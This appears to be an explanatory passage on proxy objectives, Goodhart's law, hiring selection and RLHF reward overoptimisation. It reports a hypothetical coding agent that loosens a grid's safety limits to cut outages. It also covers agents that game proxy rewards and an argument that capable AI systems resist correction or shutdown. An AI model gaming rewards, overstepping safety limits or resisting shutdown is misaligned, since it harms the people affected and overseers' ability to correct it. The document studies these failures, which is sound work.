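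Including every attribute is not enough if the objective trades them off wrongly. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses when maximising a proxy is harmful. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth criticised the earlier model for covering only proxies that leave attributes out. Cross and colleagues study proxies that increase with every attribute. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which one attribute can rise only if another falls. They prove that if any state on this frontier has low utility, some proxy of this kind will lead to it. In the website example, a weight of 20 on revenue and 1 on each other attribute leads to about (9.96, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50), with a utility of 11.5, which is worse than leaving out diversity and well-being altogether. The theorem does not show how likely a designer is to end up with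 such a proxy.

### Choosing people and directing their work

A model that screens job applications fits this theory badly because it chooses among people as they are and cannot convert an applicant's helpfulness into output. The proof of the first theorem requires a feasible state with slightly less of an omitted attribute and slightly more of an included one, and the pool may contain no such applicant. If output and helpfulness are unrelated among applicants, selecting on output leaves average helpfulness unchanged. If both follow bell curves and have a correlation of −0.3, the top 10% on output are about half a standard deviation less helpful than average, which is a real loss but leaves helpfulness far above its minimum.

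Employees can shift their effort from one task to another, so if only some tasks are rewarded, they may neglect the others. Economists call this the multitask problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates it with proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics argued that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills.

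Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills (task 1), which tests measure, and higher-order thinking (task 2), which nothing measures. If the teacher would do some of each without a bonus, the best bonus per unit of measured performance is

α = (B₁ − B₂c₁₂/c₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(c₁₁ − c₁₂²/c₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the school of a little more effort on each task. c₁₁ and c₂₂ are how fast the teacher's personal cost of extra effort on each task rises as the teacher does more of that task, and c₁₂ is how fast it rises as the teacher does more of the other task. The denominator reduces the bonus when the teacher dislikes risk (r) and test scores are noisy (σ²).

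If the test has no noise, the denominator is 1. Let B₁ = 1, c₂₂ = 1 and c₁₂ = 0.5. When the unmeasured task is equally valuable (B₂ = 1), the best bonus is 0.5, half of what extra work on basic skills is worth. When it is twice as valuable (B₂ = 2), the best bonus is zero, even though the test measures basic skills perfectly. But if work on one task makes the other easier, so that c₁₂ = −0.5, the best bonus with B₂ = 1 rises to 1.5. An incomplete measure therefore does little harm when doing the measured work makes the omitted work easier.

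Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a case in which a fixed wage is always best. A builder's work is worthless to the homeowner without some care over details that nobody can measure, and the builder finds work on details and work on speed equally demanding. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead the builder to put all their effort into speed. With a fixed wage, the builder has no preference about how to divide their effort and can follow the homeowner's wishes. This result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus.

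The evidence cited for the theory is indirect but consistent with it. Among electronics firms, difficulty in measuring each salesperson's results was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent agents. The theory expects employed staff to have weaker incentives than agents. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentives at all. According to the theory, strong incentives would lead these managers to neglect the long-term value of a business they do not own.

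One remedy is to divide the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another does the rest for a fixed wage. An employer could treat software similarly by letting it optimise only tasks for which the measure is nearly complete.

The multitask problem also affects hiring models through their labels. Once a company pays employees based on sales, those with the best sales figures may be people who stopped helping colleagues, and a model trained on those figures will rate similar applicants highly.

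### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

An objective can also go wrong by including something extra. Designers often reward steps towards a goal because a system learns faster from frequent feedback. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that treating such steps even slightly as goals in themselves can lead to the worst possible result.

The example has three states, which could describe a software agent that recruits staff. Each month the agent is waiting for a vacancy (worth 0), interviewing (worth −1, because it costs money) or making a good hire (worth 20). While it waits, the chance of moving on to interviews is 1/15 a month. After a month of interviews it can make the hire or keep interviewing, and after a hire it goes back to waiting. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 15 months waiting, one month interviewing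 and one month making a hire in each cycle, so it earns an average of (−1 + 20)/17, or about 1.12, a month.

Suppose the designers set the reward for interviewing at 2 because they know that good hires come from good interviews. By this proxy, an agent that moves on earns (2 + 20)/17, or about 1.29 a month, while one that interviews forever earns 2 a month. The agent that maximises the proxy therefore never hires anyone, and its true reward is −1 a month. Any proxy reward for interviewing above 1.25 makes interviewing forever the best policy under the proxy.

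Marklund and colleagues express the mistake as a mixture. Apart from its scale and starting point, the proxy is

r̂ = (1 − β) × r + β × V

where r is the true reward for being in a state and V is the state's value, which counts the rewards expected to follow, relative to the long-run average. Interviewing has a low reward but a high value. With the numbers above, the agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.13. The theorem is that any fixed β above zero, however small, is enough if the final reward is large and opportunities are rare. A β of 0.01 is enough, for example, if a good hire is worth 300 and the monthly chance of leaving the waiting state is 0.5%.

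This mistake can arise unintentionally. People choose actions partly for what they expect to follow, so a recruiter will prefer a step that leads to a promising interview. A common method for learning rewards from people's choices assumes that they compare only the rewards within each option. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people also consider later rewards, this method, given unlimited comparisons of single steps, learns V instead of r.

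The theorems about bad outcomes cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real proxies are unlikely to be exact mixtures of this kind. They expect trouble where a system can rarely return to the most rewarding state but can stay in a state that leads to it. For example, an agent trained on learned rewards to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung.

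Designers can reward progress more safely with a method that Andrew Ng and others described in 1999. It doesn't change which behaviour is best, and it roughly amounts to adding reward for each step forward and subtracting the same amount for each step back. The recruiting agent might gain three points when it starts interviewing and lose them when it stops, so further months of interviews would earn nothing extra.

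### Short descriptions and capable agents

Designers can fix a fault like this once they have found it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent will find more faults than anyone can list in advance. In one example, a coding agent runs a power company's software and is rewarded for having few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, which risks a catastrophic blackout.

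They compare two levels of performance. V₀ is the expected value of the best behaviour chosen with no knowledge of the world or of what people want, such as that of an untrained robot that falls over and lies still. V̄ is the expected value when a highly capable agent pursues an objective unrelated to what people want. They expect V̄ to be much lower than V₀, because the agent would rearrange the world to no good purpose. A catastrophe is performance below a threshold V† between the two. To stay above it, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about people's true preferences:

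(1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ/2), where D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂[(1 − a)/(1 − b)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the results behind V̄, and D grows as V̄ + σ/2 approaches zero. Each outcome has an average chance that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the highest of these chances. Dividing by p accounts for the need to describe alternatives, since the agent may be unable to reach a given good outcome. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer might need millions or billions of them.

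The formula produces numbers of that size only if good outcomes are extraordinarily rare. With V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ/2 = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, less than a typical digital photograph. For D alone to reach a terabyte, V̄ + σ/2 would need trillions of zeros after the decimal point. The designer only has to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, not describe one completely, which may take a terabyte.

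The proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the minimum stays just as high if a whole group is as hard to reach as any single outcome in it. That condition seems doubtful for a broad group, such as all the futures in which the grid keeps running. If a capable agent can nearly always reach that group, p is close to 1 and the minimum is small. The theorem would then not establish whether a short objective is safe or dangerous.

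The paper also has a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. An agent maximises λ × (expected proxy reward) minus a penalty for departing from the harmless behaviour behind V₀, so λ measures the optimisation pressure. However few bits the designer can provide, some proxy and some λ give an expected value above V₀, as long as some of the harmless behaviours may turn out better than others. Under the assumptions of the earlier theorem, the same proxy would be catastrophic without the penalty. The website shows a similar pattern, since its incomplete objective does most good if the system stops at (5, 5, 5, 5). But the theorem gives no method for finding the right λ, and the gain might be tiny.

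### Changing the objective along the way

These results all concern an objective that stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a designer who can revise it, using what they call the sensitivity of each attribute:

sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

The sensitivity of attribute i is the extra utility from spending a little more of the limited resources on it. On the website it equals 1/(2sᵢ), so the lowest attributes are the most sensitive. At (2, 2, 6, 6), it is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so revenue plus engagement is a good objective to start with. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal, and the designers should stop the system. If they notice the problem only at (7, 7, 1, 1), they should switch the objective to diversity and well-being.

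Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an objective containing the most sensitive attributes increases utility as long as the changes are small, so a designer who keeps revising the objective can keep increasing utility. The proof assumes that the robot makes only small changes between the designer's reviews, and that it is efficient, meaning it lowers omitted attributes only as much as needed to raise the included ones. A wasteful robot might destroy an omitted attribute for a negligible gain, and the designer could rule out a loss only by switching the robot off immediately.

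Another approach is to prevent the robot from changing the omitted attributes. With diversity and well-being fixed at 6, the website reaches (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6), a utility of 19.5. The designers could then fix engagement and well-being and optimize revenue plus diversity, which brings revenue and diversity to 5 each. Doing the same with engagement and well-being raises the total to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly pairing the most and least sensitive attributes leads to the best attainable state, given diminishing returns and similar conditions on the constraint.

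Both approaches require the designers to know how much each attribute currently matters, including those they left out, perhaps because they could not measure them or had not thought of them. Revision is most useful for things that people can see but cannot put into a formula. A sales manager may notice within weeks that staff on commission have stopped training newcomers, and can change the bonus. An employer using a hiring model may wait a year or more to see how its hires turn out, and by then the model may have screened thousands of other applicants using the old objective.

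## How selection and gaming weaken a proxy

A proxy can track the target well across all applicants but badly among the few at the top of the list. It can also stop tracking the target once applicants learn what it is. Manheim and Garrabrant divide such failures into four variants of Goodhart's law, which might look like this in hiring:

- Regressional: selecting high scores also selects lucky errors. The person with the best interview score is probably good, but probably also had a good day.
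- Extremal: a relationship that holds over the usual range breaks down beyond it. Five years' experience may be better than two, but this doesn't show that forty is better than twenty.
- Causal: raising the proxy does not raise the target, because the proxy was never a cause of it. If conscientious students tend to volunteer, a university that makes everyone volunteer does not make them conscientious.
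- Adversarial: people with aims of their own learn what the proxy is and exploit it, for instance by copying phrases from the job advertisement into their applications.

Regressional and extremal failures can happen even if nobody outside the company knows about the measure, while causal and adversarial failures happen only when somebody acts on it.

### Selecting the top scorers

The simplest case is Y = Y* + B, where the error B is unrelated to Y* and both follow bell curves. If the employer could select on Y*, the selected group's average Y* would be i standard deviations above the average for all applicants. If the employer selects on Y instead, it would be ρ × i standard deviations above, where ρ is the correlation between Y and Y*. The table uses ρ = 0.5.

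| Share selected | Gain with a perfect measure | Gain with the proxy | Correlation between Y and Y* among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.18 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.68 | 0.15 |

An employer who selects the top 1% gains 1.33 standard deviations, compared with 2.67 from a perfect measure. The people selected are also much worse than their scores suggest. At this correlation the errors have three times the variance of Y*, and on the scale of Y*, the top 1% have scores 5.33 standard deviations above average. A quarter of that reflects Y*, and the rest is favorable error. Most of these people will disappoint the employer, but they are still far better than applicants chosen at random.

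The values in the last column fall because of range restriction. The proxy becomes a weaker predictor of who is best within the selected group, even though the gain increases with each row.

### When very large errors are common

The bell curve matters to this result because it makes very large errors extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome of hard selection depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

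Suppose Y* is spread evenly from 0 for a hopeless applicant to 1 for an ideal one, so the average is 0.5. Three proxies each have a correlation of 0.86 with Y* and differ only in the shape of their errors. The first has normal errors, which follow a bell curve. The second has exponential errors, which have a heavier tail. The third has power-law errors, which have the heaviest tail, where doubling the size of a large error makes it only eight times rarer. The table gives the average Y* of the people selected.

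| Share selected | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 1% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 0.1% | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.62 |

With exponential errors, selecting fewer than about 17% of applicants brings no further gain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure higher neither helps nor harms. With power-law errors, the average peaks when the employer selects about 14% of applicants and declines when it selects fewer. This is their strong Goodhart's law, in which the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers.

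The decline happens because nobody's Y* can exceed 1, so a very high score has to come mostly from a very large error, which almost any applicant can have. An ideal applicant is more than 200 times as likely as a hopeless one to pass the cut-off for the top 10%, but only about four times as likely to pass the cut-off for the top 0.1%. As the cut-off rises further, the ratio approaches one and the average Y* approaches 0.5, as if the employer had picked at random. So as long as the errors are unrelated to Y*, even the strong form leaves the employer no worse off than without selection, though worse off than with a less strict cut-off.

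The effect of selection also depends on the tail of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if exceptional candidates are more common than exceptional errors, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers approaches one, so the proxy improves as selection becomes harsher. If both tails are heavy but the errors have the heavier one, the harm still occurs, but only under much harsher selection. In one of their examples, where the proxy was almost perfect to begin with, it appears only when someone selects about one candidate in four million. Few employers have that many applicants, although an algorithm searching through possible designs might consider that many.

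They also offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, which is to select a share no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1). With a correlation ρ of 0.9, the minimum is 48% of candidates, and with 0.99 it is 14%. Selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. An employer can ignore the rule when errors are normal, and even for heavy tails it is very rough. At a correlation of 0.5 it gives a minimum of 173% of candidates, and for the power-law proxy in the table it gives 60%, when the best share was 14%. Part of the discrepancy comes from a mistake in the derivation, which takes the variance of a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 to be 1, when it is 1/12.

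An employer can often judge whether a measure's errors are likely to have a heavy tail. A rating from 1 to 5 can be wrong by at most 4 points, so its errors don't. Sales figures are riskier because one huge order may come by luck. A company that promotes only its top salesperson each year may be promoting people for their luck.

### When the errors depend on quality

In practice, errors are often related to Y*, unlike those considered so far. For example, managers may exaggerate the merits of strong employees. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze two such cases in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). They also change the definitions, calling a case benign if the correlation among top scorers fades but the goal still reaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong only if the goal falls to its minimum. Under these definitions, normal errors are benign and the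 power-law example in the table is only weak.

In their first case, goal and error both follow bell curves and may be correlated. Write a for the variance of Y*, b for the variance of the error and c for the covariance between them. If the employer accepts everyone with a score above a high cut-off m, the average Y* of those accepted is approximately

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the goal keeps rising with m as long as a is larger than b, whatever the covariance, so the case remains benign under dependence. The covariance does change the size of the gain, but whether it increases or reduces it depends on how the employer sets the cut-off. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and a fixed cut-off, a covariance of −0.3 raises the fraction from 0.67 to 0.78, and they conclude that negative covariance is good for the goal. But most employers have a fixed number of vacancies, and for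 them negative covariance usually reduces the gain. If an employer selects the top 10% with the same a and b, the gain is 1.43 standard deviations with no covariance, 1.30 with a covariance of −0.3 and 1.57 with one of +0.3. Managers who flatter their best staff make the covariance positive, which would, in this respect, make the ratings more useful for selection.

The second case is strong by either definition. The goal has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, the error has a heavy tail, and the candidates with the lowest Y* have the largest errors. As the cut-off rises, the average Y* of those selected falls towards 0, so hard selection is far worse than picking at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that a lighter error tail does more damage at a given high cut-off, which seems to contradict the earlier results. The contradiction disappears if we fix the share selected instead. In the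 extreme, selecting one candidate in a million gives an average Y* of about one millionth, whatever the exact weight of the tail.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that selection can have even worse results when the goal has no minimum. In their example, the measure's error has an average of zero and the same variance for every value of the goal, but a heavier tail for worse values. As selection on the measure becomes stronger, the average value of the goal falls without limit. A team that checked only the average and variance of the errors would not detect the problem.

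These examples are constructed, and neither paper shows how common such cases are. But something similar could happen in hiring, because people who cannot do a job have the most to gain from inventing a record of doing it well.

### Applicants who respond to the measure

Computer scientists use the term strategic classification for problems in which people can change their inputs once they know the rule. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70 on a test, an interview is worth $500 to each applicant, and coaching raises scores by one point for every $50 without teaching anything useful for the job. Everyone who would have scored between 60 and 70 buys coaching and passes. The employer can respond by raising the cut-off to 80. It then interviews the same people it would have interviewed originally, but those who would have scored between 70 and 80 without coaching now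 have to pay for it to get an interview.

That remedy works only because coaching costs everyone the same. If some applicants can gain 20 points because a relative coaches them for $25 a point, they need a natural score of only 60 to reach the cut-off of 80, while everyone else needs 70. No single cut-off then restores the original selection. Raising a score through coaching is also not always gaming. If the coaching taught the job as well, the higher scores would reflect better applicants, and the employer should welcome them.

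Applicants' response to a model also changes the data for the next one. When a company retrains its model each year, the new version learns from applications that people wrote to score well with the previous version. Researchers call it performativity, or performative prediction, when a model changes the population it makes predictions about. Maier and colleagues describe training as a search for the best point on a landscape, and performativity as a landscape that moves during the search. They leave performativity out of their main argument because they consider the results too preliminary.

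El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated an algorithm that makes 100 recommendations to a user, adjusting each one after the user asks for more or less of something. The user's stated taste drifts towards whatever they have already seen. The designers' measure represents the user's original taste correctly but gives it ten times its proper weight, so it underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the correlation between the measure and the goal was 0.8. However, the setting with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539. The researchers describe the simulation as suggestive but not compelling evidence about real systems.

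### AI-written applications

Gaming a proxy sometimes takes enough effort to be informative. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that employers can learn from a signal with no value in itself if good workers can produce it more easily than others. A cover letter written for a particular job may be such a signal. Writing it does not make anyone a better programmer, but it takes effort that able workers may find more worthwhile. Language models can write such a letter in seconds, so it no longer requires that effort and may no longer help employers identify able workers.

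Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this in *Making Talk Cheap* with data from Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short online tasks. They studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model graded how closely each proposal fitted the job advertisement, on a scale from 0 to 18, with a deduction for text the applicant had copied from an earlier proposal. The researchers measured effort by the time between an applicant's first click on the advertisement and submitting the proposal.

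Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, applicants who spent longer on their proposals wrote more tailored ones, and this held even among proposals by the same person. On jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved the applicant's chances of being hired as much as asking for $25.67 less. Employers had good reason to favor tailored proposals, because each extra point on the tailoring scale was associated with a rise of 1.7 percentage points in the chance that the person hired would finish the job with a five-star review.

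By the spring of 2024, tailoring was worth only $14.85 and no longer predicted good reviews. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took less time were more tailored. Scores across all proposals varied more than before, so employers could still tell proposals apart, but the differences no longer predicted who would do the job well. Time spent still predicted good reviews, but employers cannot see it.

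Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The effect is large partly because tailoring had been a good proxy by the standards of hiring, with an estimated correlation of 0.55 with ability. Able workers also tend to charge more, so they are hired less often when employers choose on price. Total economic gains fell by only 1%. The effects were probably smaller in practice by 2024, because employers were still giving tailoring some weight.

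Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than 5 million cover letters for web programming and internet marketing jobs on the same website, from around the time it launched an AI writing tool in April 2023. Only workers with certain paid memberships could use the tool, so they could compare changes among workers with and without access. They estimate that using the tool made a letter 1.31 standard deviations more tailored, and workers whose earlier letters were poorly tailored gained the most. They found weaker evidence that access helped workers get a reply from the employer.

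As tailored letters became common, the correlation between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which were which, so applicants who still wrote each letter by hand lost much of the benefit. Employers who had recently hired on the website reacted more strongly. The correlation between replies and an applicant's reputation score, which summarises past work on the site, rose by 22%.

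Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or the completion of jobs in the five months after the launch. This is hard to reconcile with a large immediate loss, and suggests that employers partly made up for the weaker signal by using another one, reputation. But reputation is also a proxy, and it doesn't help good workers who have just joined. Both studies cover small freelance jobs on one website, which always displays workers' past records. Employers filling permanent posts may have fewer other signals to use.

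### AI screeners that favour AI-written text

When the employer also uses a language model to read applications, an applicant can gain from wording that suits the model. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. They had several language models write a new version of each résumé's opening summary from the rest of the document. They then showed a model the human summary and its own, without the rest of the résumé, and asked it to choose the stronger one.

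When the larger models had to choose between their own summary and a human one, they picked their own about 84% to 91% of the time, a margin of 67 to 82 percentage points, after statistical adjustment for features of the writing. This preference could still be justified if the AI summaries were better in ways the adjustment missed. The researchers asked people to judge a sample, and found that three leading models still chose their own summaries in cases where the human judges preferred the human one. This check is fairly weak because only three people judged each type of comparison.

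The term "self-preference" may also be misleading, because much of the effect may be a general preference for the way language models write. When models chose between two AI-written summaries, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o tended to choose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own.

Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five candidates, each with a human-written and an AI-written version of their résumé, and the model had to fill four places. The AI-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. Telling GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the text reduced its margin from 82 points to 61. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced it to 30. But two extra voters who chose at random would have cut it to 41, so some of that improvement may come from making the decision less informed.

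A larger experiment suggests that wording matters less once the screener sees the rest of the application. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), 11 language models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the models scored them from 1 to 10. When the screeners saw only the letters, those by the highest-scoring model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 0.45 points above average, and those by the lowest-scoring, a small model that can run on a laptop, scored 0.53 below. When the screeners also saw the candidate's CV, the highest-scoring model's advantage shrank to 0.12 points.

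A small difference in scores can change who gets through. The researchers ranked the 50 candidates by CV alone, gave the stronger 25 letters from one model and the weaker 25 letters from another, and ranked everyone again. When everyone used the same model, the letters pushed about two of the stronger 25 out of the top half. The worst combination of models pushed out another 1.8. Most applicant pools would be less lopsided, since strong candidates would not all use the worst tool.

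Pagan and colleagues traced most of the effect to simple features of the text. The most important by far was how closely a letter's wording matched the job advertisement. All nine screeners rewarded a close match, the kind of tailoring that had just lost its value on Freelancer.com. No human recruiter judged the applications, and none of the candidates had actually applied for these jobs, so the study is better evidence of inconsistency between screeners' scores than of mistakes in hiring. It also compares only applicants who use AI.

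In Y = Y* + B, the choice of writing tool is now part of B. An employer could correct for it if it knew which tool each applicant used, but applicants rarely disclose this. If people with less money use weaker tools, the error will also differ between groups.

### An argument for a limit on optimisation

Maier and colleagues use the theorems about tails to argue that developers should limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems, meaning systems built to do a wide range of tasks. The argument has five steps:

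1. Training never produces a model that fully meets its stated objective.
2. The stated objective never fully captures what the developers want.
3. Under strong optimisation pressure, a gap between objective and goal can make further progress on the objective harmful.
4. Nobody can tell in advance where this starts, because that would require a mathematical description of the goal.
5. Capable systems that pursue goals over long periods tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, since these help with almost any goal. A system with the wrong objective would therefore resist correction, and the loss of control could be permanent.

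They conclude that developers should stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the size of their models so that optimisation cannot go too far.

The support for these steps is uneven. Dividing the training shortfall into three errors is simple mathematics, and nobody seriously doubts that the errors are above zero in practice. The second step rests on a persuasive but informal argument that human preferences are vague, depend on context and sometimes contradict one another. For the third, El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that harm can occur with certain combinations of goal and error but does not occur with others. Maier and colleagues' argument requires the harmful combinations to be typical. They argue that these are typical because the gap can grow in any of the many respects that the objective leaves out, but they call the strong form only a "plausible" default. They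 assume the fifth step, though they cite theoretical work, as well as experiments in which AI models resisted being shut down.

The theorems may also not apply to training. They concern someone who draws candidates from a fixed distribution and keeps those with the highest scores, as an employer does with applicants, whereas training changes one model gradually. Maier and colleagues connect the two by treating the possible results of training as a distribution and stronger training as selection from its top end. This is reasonable, but nobody knows what the tails of that distribution look like, and a different training method would change them.

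The fourth step also creates a problem for the conclusion. The argument is a reason for caution, but if nobody knows where the harm begins, they can't know how early to stop or how large the safety margin is. A limit might come too late to help, or so early that it gives up large benefits for nothing.

The main reply is that people use imperfect proxies all the time and are often better off for it. The employer in the first table gained 1.33 standard deviations from a measure that was three-quarters error. Neth, though a critic of proxies, clarifies what "better off" means by separating two kinds of loss. The first is how far the result of maximising the proxy falls short of the best possible result, and the second is how much worse it is than the situation at the start.

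In Neth's example, value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. With limited resources, the highest attainable total is about 6.64. Maximising happiness alone gives 4.25, about 2.4 less, wherever the society starts. Compared with its starting total, a society that begins with 2 of each gains 0.25, and one that begins with 3 of each loses 1.75. Even the shortfall of 2.4 may be acceptable, because finding out what is truly valuable and pursuing it could use up more value than that.

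Neth also points out that the mathematical results on omitted attributes show where optimisation ends up in the long run, but not how soon it gets there. The final outcome is worse than the starting point if some omitted attribute matters so much that reducing it to its minimum would outweigh every possible gain elsewhere. Neth finds this condition plausible in many cases, so he does not conclude that proxies are safe. He suggests pursuing a proxy until things seem to be getting worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This requires only a general sense of whether things are improving, so nobody has to find the danger point in advance.

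The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether people can notice the harm and stop in time. An employer whose new test selects poor staff will probably find out within a year or two and can drop it, though only after making some bad hires. Neth accepts that an AI system might prevent people from switching it off, and in that case the good record of ordinary proxies is little reassurance.

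## Human approval as a training target for language models

Chatbot developers face much the same problem as the employer. They want the model to give answers that are accurate, clear, suitably cautious and the right length, but people disagree about how much each of these matters. Often nobody can check whether an answer was good, either. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to sign a lease may never find out if the advice was sound. So developers train the model on whether people approve of its answers, because they can record that.

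The employer has no performance records for the applicants it rejected, but a developer can pay people to label any answer a model generates, including answers no user would have seen. However, each label describes only how good the answer looks to the person judging it.

### From comparisons to a reward model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers take a language model that can already write fluently, sample two answers to the same question, and ask a person which is better. A lenient judge and a strict one can agree on which answer is better, so comparisons avoid one fault of supervisors' ratings.

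People are too slow to judge every answer that training produces. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the judgments. It reads a question and an answer and returns a score, r. The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula assigns to the person's actual choice, so training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

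Suppose that 60% of people prefer a brief answer to a question and 40% prefer a thorough one. The reward model's best-fitting scores put the brief answer ahead by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if everyone preferred the brief answer but 40% chose the thorough one because they misread the answers, so the scores don't show whether people disagreed about values or made a mistake.

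### Optimising against the reward model

The simplest way to use a reward model is to sample n answers and show the user the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. The alternative is to retrain the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the standard objective in a form equivalent to this:

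maximise E[r(x, z)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the question, z is the answer, π₀ gives the starting model's probability for each answer, and π gives the retrained model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. For one question, it is the sum of π(z) × log[π(z)/π₀(z)] over all answers, which is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The weight β sets the penalty for this divergence, so a small β means strong optimisation pressure.

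The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If the starting model gives brief and thorough answers equally often, then with β = 1 the retrained model gives the brief answer 60% of the time, the same rate at which human judges preferred it. With β = 0.1, which means stronger optimisation, it gives the brief answer 98% of the time, even though the judges' preference is still only 60%.

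Gans also gives an example with three possible answers to a question.

| Answer | Starting probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. The third answer has the most of this feature, so it gets the highest reward despite being the worst. The starting model rarely gives this answer, and reward and quality have a correlation of 0.88 across its answers, so a developer who checked a sample would probably be satisfied.

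The next table shows what happens if the developer picks the highest-scoring of n samples.

| n | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A few samples help because they usually include the first answer and rarely the third. With 100 samples, the chance of drawing the third answer at least once is 87%, and one copy is enough for it to be selected. From n = 19 onwards, the user would be better off with one answer picked at random, even though the average reward keeps rising with n.

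Retraining follows the same pattern. With β at about 0.035, average quality reaches 0.86, higher than with any value of n. With β at 0.005, it falls to 0.55, and it approaches 0.4 as β goes to zero. The penalty works well if the developer chooses the right weight, but finding that weight requires some knowledge of true quality.

### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in real language models. They could not afford enough human judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This large model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers held out 10% for testing and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored the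 results with the large one.

The large model's score rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to the data, the curves were

- best-of-n: score = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: score = d × (a − b × log d)

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their scores began to fall at a greater distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

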